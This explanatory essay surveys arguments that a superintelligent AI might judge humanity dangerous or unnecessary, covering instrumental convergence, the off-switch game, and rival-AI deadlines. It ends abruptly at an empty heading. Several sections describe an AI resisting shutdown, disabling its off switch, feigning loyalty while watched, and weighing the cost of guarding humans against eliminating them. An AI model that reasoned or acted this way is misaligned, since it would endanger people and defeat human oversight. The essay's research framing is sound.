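# Why a superintelligent AI might judge humanity dangerous or unnecessary: the arguments, the evidence and the rabbits-in-Australia analogy

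## The claim and the ideas behind it

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use *superintelligence* to mean an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and invention. Nobody has built one. Some of these researchers argue that a superintelligence could end human control of the world, or human life altogether, for practical reasons. They say that if a highly capable AI had goals that differed from what its makers or users intended, it could conclude that it would achieve those goals more easily without humans, or without humans who are free to interfere. An AI with such unintended goals is called *misaligned*.

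A misaligned AI would not necessarily treat people as expendable, because it might still care about them to some degree, much as a parent with strange ideas about diet still cares about their child. The argument applies most strongly to an *indifferent* AI, which places no value, positive or negative, on human survival in itself. Such an AI would keep people alive for as long as that helped it achieve something else.

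### What "judge" means

In this claim, an AI "judges" humanity dangerous or unnecessary if, when planning, it compares courses of action and ranks one without people highest. The claim does not require the AI to resent or fear humans.

*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to explain how an AI can have an aim without desiring anything. Deep Blue calculates what each available move could lead to and chooses moves that belong to plans ending in checkmate. In that sense, it aims at checkmate. Karnofsky then imagines an AI assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, which a user has told to buy a great television for a great price. The assistant could email sellers, mislead them, write code or exploit security holes. Whether it does any of these depends on how well they serve the purchase,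 and requires neither malice nor consciousness.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention. They also caution that, although extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Popular versions of the argument often omit this caution.

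### Many goals, the same means

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with the agent's other goals, as money does for people. The argument that very different AIs would share a set of instrumental goals goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, mainly to his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008.

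The transcript of a talk he gave the following month, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, contains the now well-known example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess and which is capable enough to understand its own situation. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own measure. It therefore has a reason to stay on, even though nobody programmed it to want to live. The robot also does better at chess with more space, time, energy and matter, and its score doesn't count the harm it does to others in getting them. Omohundro thought the result would resemble "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He expected this from every design, including neural networks and theorem provers, because the pressure comes from having a goal at all.

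He called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". This definition leaves room for a designer to remove them, and he concluded that people should design such systems very carefully. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to the word "drive" because it sounds like an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have no urge to file their tax returns, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

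Bostrom gave the idea its current name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. In his version, certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals, since an agent with altered goals will stop working for the old ones
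- becoming smarter
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Even a modest goal can lead to this. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep spending resources on recounting them, as long as each recount made it slightly more certain of the total and no other action was worth more to it.

Bostrom lists several limits to the thesis. An agent may find expansion a waste of effort if it lacks easy ways of turning raw matter into something useful, or if it faces competitors of similar power. An agent can also have reasons to change its own goals, for example to make a promise that others will believe. The thesis predicts a tendency across many possible agents, which is a weaker claim than a forecast about any particular one. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares the thesis with human behavior, noting that plenty of people want to be rich but hardly any try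 to get there by first taking over the world. He explains that this isn't a realistic option for one human among others, and that at least some people would think it wrong even if it were. He doubts that either restraint would hold for a sufficiently powerful AI.

### Intelligence with almost any goal

The second idea is that great intelligence does not reliably come with good ends. If it did, shared means would be little cause for worry. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. (Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where moving along one doesn't change your position on the other.) His examples are deliberately silly. An AI might care only about calculating digits of pi, or about counting the grains of sand on Boracay,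 an island in the Philippines.

An obvious objection is that anything so intelligent would notice that such a life is pointless, or that killing people is wrong. Bostrom's reply depends largely on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom extends this to morality. Even if there are moral facts, and fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Readers who think real understanding includes moral understanding can deny that this machine really understands, but it could still plan just as well.

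Critics of the wider argument sometimes accept this part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent advocate of the claim, asked the economist Bryan Caplan which step he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the formulation too full of jargon to judge.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, and leaves open which ones developers will actually produce. Bostrom thought a pi-calculating AI was probably easier to build than a benevolent one, but he wrote before the era of language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human text and aren't made by writing a final goal into the code. The case for unintended goals now rests mostly on how training works. Karnofsky describes a person who rewards an AI for answers the person believes are right. An AI that has learned to say whatever the person will approve of does as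 well as a truthful one when the person is right, and better when the person is mistaken, so the training favours seeking approval over telling the truth. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring, yet humans pursue status and pleasure and invented contraception.

To see the default case clearly, Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures. He says he finds the last step, from unintended aims to a threat against all of humanity, less convincing than the rest. That seems the right step to doubt. Training plausibly produces goals slightly different from the intended ones, but it is much harder to establish that those goals will be ambitious enough, and indifferent enough to people, for the instrumental argument to apply in full.

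### How the claim took its present form

Worry about thinking machines is older than either thesis. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence among the technologies that might determine whether humanity has a future. The line people remember comes from Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms ..."

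People often quote the remark without its context. Yudkowsky was discussing an AI that could already rearrange matter on a very large scale, and the sentence describes what would follow if that AI were indifferent to humans. A few pages earlier he warned against the leap from "it could do this" to "it would want to", which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) restated the position under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" and dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines resent their low status, as science fiction.

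Bostrom's 2012 paper then combined the two theses and concluded that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as that yields the most digits, but would stop once it expected to get more by destroying humanity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought this argument to a general readership. The most recent full restatement is *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It keeps the original structure but gives more room to one motive for destroying humanity, which is that humans who can build one superintelligence can build another.

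### Four reasons to remove people

Discussions of the claim often run together several reasons that work differently and call for different replies.

**Humans are a threat.** People might switch the AI off, damage or obstruct the machinery it runs on, or build a rival AI with other goals. The AI might take precautions even if it thought these threats were unlikely. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the possible rival as the most pressing danger, because people rather than the AI would decide when it arrived, and that could push a young AI to act before it was ready.

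**Humans are resources, or hold them.** Human bodies are made of usable matter, and people occupy land and consume energy that could serve other purposes. An AI could take these resources without hostility, just as a farmer can remove a hedge to enlarge a field without having anything against the hedge. Bostrom is surer of this reason than of the previous one, writing that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Those resources could still be worth very little to a superintelligence.

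**Humans are no longer useful.** An AI that depends on people to run power stations and make chips has a reason to keep them alive and working. That reason disappears once machines do the work. When lifts got push buttons, building owners stopped paying lift operators but did not harm them. Uselessness removes a protection but gives the AI no motive to harm people, so it is dangerous only in combination with one of the other reasons.

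**Humans die as a side effect.** Driving through the countryside on a summer evening kills insects, though their deaths don't help the driver. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes, which would make human survival unlikely. This case overlaps with the resource reason, because the AIs' goal is to get energy and the deaths are incidental. An AI that cared about people even slightly would avoid killing them as a side effect if that were easy, but caring about them would not remove any threat they posed to it.

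### Having a reason, being able, and what would happen to people

None of these reasons shows that an AI could act on it. Karnofsky argues for ability in a separate essay and asks here only what an AI would aim at. For an AI acting on its own, Sienicki and Sienicki consider separately what it can do, how far it acts without approval, what systems it can reach, whether it keeps running, how well it plans against opposition, and how weak the safeguards are. They say each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. An AI is dangerous only if it has both a reason to act against people and the means to do so, so a very powerful AI is harmless only as long as it has no such reason.

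A *takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains control that humans can no longer reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Karnofsky's phrase "defeating humanity" similarly covers killing people and containing them so that they cannot interfere. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no say over the future. They require stronger evidence for claims of extinction, because people live in many places and some could survive and adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

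The four reasons point to different outcomes. An AI that sees people only as a threat could stop at disempowering them, just as the shopkeeper stops at the locks. One that wants all the matter and energy people use has a reason to go further. Many arguments about whether a superintelligence would "get rid of" humanity don't keep these outcomes separate, so a good argument that an AI would take over can be mistaken for an argument that it would cause extinction.

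### The evidence and its reach

No superintelligence exists to observe, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. They use formal models to work out what an idealised agent would do under stated assumptions, including when it would let people switch it off. The results can be correct for that agent without showing that any real system resembles it. History and biology offer cases in which a stronger party met a weaker one, or a newcomer overran a continent, as rabbits did in Australia. But those cases all involved living things with evolved appetites, which an AI need not have. Experiments place current AI models in staged situations where a person is an obstacle to the model's task. These experiments do test AI, but the models are far weaker than a superintelligence, and the staging may affect the results. Reports of real incidents avoid the staging but cannot show how a system would act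 with much greater power. Surveys record the opinions of specialists, who have only this same evidence to go on.

Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly argue that research on existing systems can show that particular kinds of failure happen, but that it does not by itself give a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Karnofsky compares the risk to a military coup, whose plotters have reason to look loyal until they act. If he is right, a capable misaligned AI under observation would behave as well as a safe one for as long as people could still stop it. That makes good test results less reassuring, but it also weakens the claim as a scientific hypothesis, because its supporters can explain away a good record. Researchers could tell a misaligned AI from a safe one with evidence about how it reaches its decisions, or about what it does when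 it has grounds to believe nobody is watching.

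## Theory: humans as a threat to be removed, guarded or ignored

A superintelligence that people could not defeat might still have a reason to fear them, because people who have built one superintelligence can probably build another, and the second could be a real problem for the first. Nate Soares makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He thinks that taking people apart for materials would be easier for the AI than building everything to withstand whatever they made next.

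An AI could also leave people alive and monitor them, an option Soares considers in a footnote. The monitoring would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a rival, even as people tried to evade it. He expects killing them to be much easier.

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would kill people for energy and materials anyway, and he offers the threat they pose as an additional reason. The threat should be examined separately, because an AI that had no use for human land or bodies could still treat what people might build as a threat. His essay covers only an AI that really is indifferent, and he leaves it to other work to address whether AIs would be. Within those limits, he compares the disadvantages of the AI's options but doesn't quantify them.

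### A rival sets a deadline

A rival AI might take some of the resources the first AI wants, or destroy it. The website *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that the first AI would also face a deadline that only people control.

This makes a rival AI harder to deal with than an off switch. The website describes an AI that protects itself from shutdown by hiding copies of itself, for example in a solar-powered trailer in a desert. Hiding would do little against a rival, because the rival's makers could spoil the first AI's plans without finding it.

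The website also says that the AI would prevent people from detonating nuclear weapons near its installations and permanently remove their ability to create competing AIs. Failing that, it would seek a lead so large that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it, though the website says this may be impossible if some attacks always take substantial resources to defend against. Each of these measures takes an ability away from people, which the AI could do by killing them but might also do by taking their computers.

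Some readers doubted that a human-built rival would matter. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that a superintelligence would be far better than humanity at building further superintelligences, so its main concern would be whether its own successors kept its goals. Another answered that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first commenter replied that human-built AIs would stay relevant only if some ceiling on intelligence kept the first AI from getting far ahead. This seems right for an AI with a long lead, but it is much less convincing for the first months, when a second laboratory might be only slightly behind.

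Another commenter objected that Soares writes throughout as if a single AI would be in charge. *If Anyone Builds It* replies in a footnote that a coalition of superintelligences would have the same motive, because members who had just agreed how to divide the universe wouldn't want to divide it again with a newcomer. The motive weakens as the coalition grows. If all shares are equal, a lone AI would lose half of what it has to a newcomer, while each member of a coalition of nine would lose only a tenth of its share.

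More arguments support the idea that an AI would fear being switched off than that it would fear rivals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) accepts Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about self-preservation and adds one based on training. Developers train many AIs by giving them a numerical reward for good performance. A capable AI might seize the mechanism that delivers the reward and use it to reward itself, and it would then have to stop anyone from taking the mechanism back. Even if its needs were modest, anyone able to cut off its reward would be a danger to it. Bengio and colleagues also expect that some people may deliberately release self-preserving AIs for profit, to do harm, or because they want AI to replace humanity.

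### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game between one human and one robot to work out when a machine would let a human switch it off.

1. The robot has a plan in mind. The plan is worth some amount U to the human, which may be positive or negative, and the robot may be unsure how much.
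2. The robot chooses whether to carry out the plan at once, to switch itself off, or to announce the plan and wait. Carrying it out at once includes disabling the off switch or getting round the human in any other way. Switching itself off is worth 0.
3. If the robot waits, the human either lets the plan go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's aim is to get the highest value for the human. It has no interests of its own.

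Suppose first that the robot is certain its plan is worth 10, and that people would stop it 40% of the time. If it disables the switch, it gets 10. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 60% chance of getting 10 and otherwise gets nothing, which averages 6, or 4 less. The robot resists because it regards every press of the switch as a mistake, even though it has no instinct to survive and is trying to help.

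Now suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, and believes that the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Leaving the human in control of the switch is therefore worth 6 more than the robot's best alternative.

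Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit of the good plans (here 6) and the expected harm of the bad ones (here 8). Waiting gives the robot free and reliable information, which can improve a decision but never make it worse.

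Real people make mistakes, and the robot's willingness to wait depends on how many. If the human judges wrongly with the same probability in either case, the example works out like this for a robot with different degrees of confidence in its plan:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
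|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the top row, a robot that stops deferring to the human switches itself off, since acting at once would do more harm than good. In the other two rows, it goes ahead without permission. A robot that is 99% sure it should act will therefore override a person who is right 97% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes what people should want. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

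If a robot's beliefs about U, the plan's real value, follow a bell curve, its gain from waiting is exactly σ² × R − |μ| × C. Here μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. R measures how strongly the human's permission depends on U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when the first term is larger, so it has to be unsure of the plan's value and trust the human's judgement. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

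Several objections go beyond the shape of the curves. One, suggested by the table, is that a robot that keeps learning what people want becomes surer of its plans and has less reason to wait. This is harmless if what it has learned is right. If its method of learning was faulty, it will end up confident and wrong, and will treat human protests as errors. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and papers on the game, including *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), cite it under that name.

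Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise another objection themselves. In their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want. A robot with no idea of what people want is useless, and uncertainty reduces its usefulness more sharply when it has more actions to choose from.

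None of this applies to an indifferent AI. The robot in the game accepts the switch because it can learn from the human's decision about the only thing it cares about. An AI that cares about digits of pi learns nothing about pi when an engineer tries to unplug it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse this case, replacing the human with a random event such as a lightning strike, and find that waiting is then never better than the best of the other choices. Like the robot that was certain its plan was worth 10, an indifferent AI gains nothing by waiting. The off-switch game therefore describes a way to build AIs to which the threat argument wouldn't apply, but it doesn't answer the argument for AIs built in other ways. How present models behave when someone tries to shut them down has to be tested by experiment.

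### Ignoring, guarding and eliminating

The robot that lost 4 by leaving its switch alone would accept a loss of up to 4 to be free of interference. The game doesn't model how it would get free. An AI in its position could ignore people and accept the risk, guard them, or eliminate them. Guarding here covers watching, disarming and confining people while leaving them alive.

Let L be what the AI loses if people succeed in stopping it, whether by shutdown, sabotage or a rival AI. The expected cost of each policy is then:

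- ignoring: p × L, where p is the chance that people succeed if the AI does nothing about them
- guarding: g + q × L, where g is the cost of the guarding and q is the chance that people succeed in spite of it
- eliminating: k + r × L, where k is the cost of the killing, including any useful work the dead would have done, and r is the chance that the attempt goes wrong and brings about the loss

An AI that gives human life no weight chooses elimination only if two inequalities hold:

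k + rL < pL

k + rL < g + qL

The first inequality means that people are dangerous enough to be worth killing, and the second means that the AI has no easier way to make them harmless. Arguments that humans could threaten a superintelligence address only the first. Soares's footnote is one of the few defenses of the second.

The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured these quantities. They are shares of everything the AI hopes to achieve, so L equals 1. The weak AI could probably win a war against humanity but couldn't be sure of it. The very strong AI has its own industry and has spread well beyond human reach.

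| Policy | Weak AI | Very strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 30% | 0.1% |
| Guard | 12% + 15% = 27% | about 1 part in a billion |
| Eliminate | 10% + 10% = 20% | about 1 part in 100 billion |

The weak AI does best by killing everyone, but a modest change in one estimate would reverse that result. Half of the 20% is the 10% chance that the attack fails and people destroy the AI in response. If that chance were above 17%, guarding would be the better policy. One of Soares's commenters thought that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity might well be unable to do it. An AI weak enough for people to threaten it could generally also lose to them. Killing everyone is therefore its best policy only if it can reliably kill people before it can reliably police them. That is possible, since one engineered disease might be enough to kill them, while guarding would take working machines wherever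 people live. Estimating how much damage people could really do requires evidence about power, chips and sabotage.

An AI might also lose less by guarding humans than Soares supposes. One commenter thought that an AI could easily take away all the specialised processors that people use to build AIs, and that it would very rarely kill people only for fear of a rival. If this lowers the risk that remains after guarding from 15% to 5%, the weak AI loses 17% by guarding and no longer has a reason to kill. Another commenter proposed destroying all human technology, because eight billion people without it wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. But most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway, as the commenter conceded, so this policy doesn't really count as guarding.

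The weak AI can also wait. If it expects to become very strong, it can put up with people for now and guard them later using almost none of its resources. The risk is that somebody builds a rival first. If the chance of that is 10% each year, waiting one year carries an expected loss of 10%, half that of attacking. Waiting three years carries an expected loss of 27%, which is more than that of attacking. The AI would therefore attack only if it needed more than about two years to grow strong. This calculation puts numbers on the deadline in *If Anyone Builds It*. It also shows that the deadline matters less if an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, because such an AI can wait with little risk. A possible rival gives the AI a strong motive to kill only if it grows slowly or if other laboratories are very close behind.

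### Would guarding be cheap enough?

The figures for guarding by the very strong AI follow an estimate by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied under Soares's essay. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity to much less than one in a billion. A commenter who agreed with him responded to Soares's point about monitoring, writing that several superintelligent AI police for each human would use few resources compared with the food and energy that the humans themselves use. The commenter added that the police could also run the human settlement and control its machinery, and that they would only be copies of the secure systems that an AI civilisation would have everywhere else.

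The reply is convincing that guarding people would be easy to sustain, since a civilisation that runs billions of robots could easily run a few billion more. It is also convincing against Soares's picture of clever antagonists who slip past their guards, because the guards would be far cleverer and people confined to a settlement would have no chip factories. But it applies only to a mature AI civilisation. The weak AI has no such guards, and if it kills people early on, it does not matter how easily they could have been guarded later.

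In the last column of the table, the very strong AI loses almost nothing by guarding people, but it loses even less by killing them. Killing takes ten times the resources of guarding in these figures, but guarding leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of trouble, and the expected loss from that risk is greater than the resources either option takes. An AI that gives no weight to human life picks the option with the lower total, however small the difference. To show that such an AI would spare people, one has to show that it would lose no more by guarding them than by killing them, not only that it would lose little. The reply about AI police doesn't attempt that.

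The reply does show that a very small preference could change the AI's decision, because the two policies differ by only about one billionth of everything it hopes to achieve. If it valued human survival by more than that for any reason, even curiosity, it would choose to guard humans. Christiano's main criticism of Soares was similar. He argued that when the difference is this small, even tiny preferences for or against humans matter more than the incidental advantages of killing them, so the discussion should be about those preferences. They could go either way, and he counted an AI that simply doesn't like humans very much among the dangers. Soares answered that the essay was only about an AI with no such preferences, and that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, would be almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

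A real AI might not act on a difference of one part in a billion. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that a system can reliably push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents and imagines one that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts like a good manager but doesn't look for strange new ways to profit, because it learned a pattern of behaviour and isn't maximising a number. Such an AI might never consider killing its critics. Grace doesn't claim that all advanced AIs would be like this, and she observes that humans, who are also imperfect maximisers, are already close enough to perfect ones to be alarming. Bengio and colleagues propose going further, by building AIs that explain the world without pursuing goals in it and so have no plans for people to interrupt.

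### When the threat argument goes through

A very strong AI would exterminate humans as a threat only if it gave human survival no weight and acted on even tiny advantages. Both are possible, but the danger people pose is no reason to think either is likely. The argument that such an AI would cause human extinction therefore depends almost entirely on a theory of what it would value.

The argument for removing humans as a threat is stronger if the AI is only somewhat more powerful than humanity. Such an AI could have reason to kill people even if it placed a modest value on their lives, because they would threaten a large part of its prospects. The argument still requires that the AI can kill people more reliably than it can disarm them, and that it can't safely wait until it is stronger. Those conditions could hold during a close race between several developers, each about to finish a superintelligence.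 They would be much less likely to hold if one AI were years ahead, or if people had already given it control of the world's supply of advanced chips.

The threat argument makes a better case for permanent disempowerment than for extinction, because the case for disempowerment assumes much less. If people have any real chance of stopping a misaligned AI that plans ahead, and the AI can reduce that chance with little effort, then it has a reason to take away their power to interfere. In the table, both AIs prefer guarding people to ignoring them. Once people were disarmed and under guard, their survival would depend on whatever other reasons the AI had to keep them or get rid of them.

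## Theory: humans as material, competitors and workers

An AI with nothing to fear from people could still want the atoms in their bodies, or the land and sunlight they use. It could also want their work, which would be a reason to keep them alive. These motives are economic, so we can roughly estimate how strong they are.

### Bodies as fuel

Human bodies would be worth very little to an AI as fuel, although Yudkowsky's line about atoms suggests that it would find them worth having. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* puts the food energy in a 66 kg man at about 144,000 kilocalories, or 600 million joules. A boy between four and seven contains less than a quarter of that. With an allowance for children, the world's 8.2 billion people contain about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules in total.

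| Source | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| All human bodies, burned | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| World energy use in a year | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth in a day | 1.5 × 10²² |
| All living things on Earth, burned | 2 × 10²² |
| The Sun's output in one second | 4 × 10²⁶ |

Human bodies would be a poor source of energy for an AI. Burning everyone would release enough energy to power the present world economy for about two and a half days, which is as much as sunlight brings to the Earth every 24 seconds. An average body holds about as much energy as 14 litres of petrol. One square metre of ordinary solar panel would collect that much in five months and could keep producing energy afterwards.

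Human bodies are no better as raw matter. Together they make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and they are mostly common elements. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as material for computers, explains that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. But even if an AI could turn all human bodies entirely into energy, it would get no more than the Sun gives off in two minutes.

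Soares responds to numbers like these in *But why would the AI kill us?* by arguing that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and living things, and that a source is worth harvesting if it holds more energy than it takes to extract. This is right for an AI with machines to spare. While machines are scarce, though, using them to gather bodies would keep them from building something more productive, so the AI would get to people late, if at all.

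His case is better for the biosphere, meaning all living things together. He remembered from a calculation made years earlier that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. Published estimates allow a check. *The Woody Planet* puts the biosphere's mass at 550 billion tonnes of carbon, about 450 billion of it in plants, and *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses the same numbers. Dry plant matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, according to *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, and releases roughly 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns. The whole biosphere therefore holds about 2 × 10²² joules, or 35 years of world energy use, of which people account for one part in 5,000.

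Averaged over the planet's whole surface, that equals about two and a half days of the sunlight that gets through the atmosphere, so Soares's figure is about four times too high as a global average. But nearly all plants grow on land, where the average is about seven days, and in forests it is around twenty. The figure he remembered is therefore close enough for the places an AI would harvest first.

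An AI still confined to Earth could use 35 years' worth of fuel to grow faster. Soares thinks even a slight speed-up would be valuable, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that left sooner could get to more of them. Stripping the planet for fuel would kill people whether or not the AI wanted their bodies.

### Losing the habitat

People need a tolerable temperature, land to grow food on and light for their crops. A fast-growing AI industry could take away any of these.

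Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Humanity currently uses about 18 trillion watts, which adds 0.015% to the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A thousand times as much would warm the surface by about 10°C on average, and ten thousand times as much would raise the average to nearly 90°C. These figures assume that nothing else about the climate changes, and they follow from the fact that a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Extra water vapour would probably make it hotter. An industry that started at today's level and doubled every year would reach a thousand times that level in ten years and ten thousand times a little over three years later.

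Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, but they take up land. Covering all the land on Earth with today's panels would yield only about 300 times present energy use, so an AI that relied on them would soon want the farmland. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more plausible and more important than the better-known danger that an AI would block out the Sun.

An AI could do that by building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Soares expects that the Earth would then freeze. It might not, because the collectors would have to shed the captured energy as infrared heat, and some of that would reach the Earth. But crops can't grow in infrared light, so people would starve anyway unless they had lamps and the power to run them.

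The Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's output (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), so the AI could let that light through and keep almost all the rest. A simple hole in a shell of collectors at Mercury's distance would have to let out more, about 1/75,000 of the Sun's light, for the Earth to receive its full share, because the Sun is a wide disc in the sky and not a point. A second set of collectors farther out could catch most of the light that missed the Earth. This would be a small engineering problem for a superintelligence that wanted to solve it, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

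### The price of sparing people

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because it would have to move its industry off the planet or let it grow more slowly. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

A month's delay would matter very little to an AI with plans for the distant future. If the resources within its reach dwindled steadily over ten billion years, it would lose about one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, similarly estimates a delay of probably less than a month and a loss well below a billionth of the AI's resources. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people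 alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to give up that smallest share might save human minds and nothing else.

Christiano argues that most societies would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on minor concerns such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could imagine putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

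Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), argues that an AI would not spare the Earth just because doing so would require giving up only a tiny share of the Sun's output. The Earth's share of that output is the same fraction as $77 is of about $170 billion, the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did want people to live would not need a large solar system to spare the energy, since all human bodies together run on about 800 billion watts, around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

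Yudkowsky was answering people who think the solar system is large enough to keep humanity safe, and he is right that its size isn't enough. But his comparison doesn't address Christiano's argument, which depends on the AI caring slightly about humans. Both would expect a completely indifferent AI to take the sunlight, and both accept that an AI that cared in the right way could leave it for humans with little loss. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care.

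Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely AIs are to have a motive to keep people alive. The Redwood notes put the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85%, including the possibility that aliens or other distant civilisations would reward an AI for doing so. A commenter who found the reasoning sensible put the chance no higher than 10–15%.

The same commenter gave an example of what slight concern might mean. Suppose an AI counts each person it kills as −1, a star that it gives to people as +10, and a star that it uses itself as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them. But it would never give them a star, because it values using the star itself 100 times as much. People would survive but have no share in the wider future. The commenter put the chance of such an AI at about 1%, because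 training that got this much right would probably have prevented a takeover.

### An AI that wants less

A superintelligence might not want all the sunlight. Grace notes that an AI need not want to control everything if its goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future.

Yudkowsky replies that developers wouldn't stop at an AI like that. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also expects companies to train AIs on harder and harder problems, and such training rewards persistence. An AI might end up with a hundred wants, and if even one were open-ended, the AI would always have a use for more energy.

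The commercial argument is the most convincing of these because it doesn't require every AI to be greedy. According to the Redwood notes, if several AIs have power and only some want rapid growth, it will still happen unless the others prevent it or they all reach an agreement. But an AI with modest wants might have reason to prevent it, since a greedy neighbour would threaten its resources too. People would benefit from this even if the AI didn't care about them at all.

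### When slight concern is not enough

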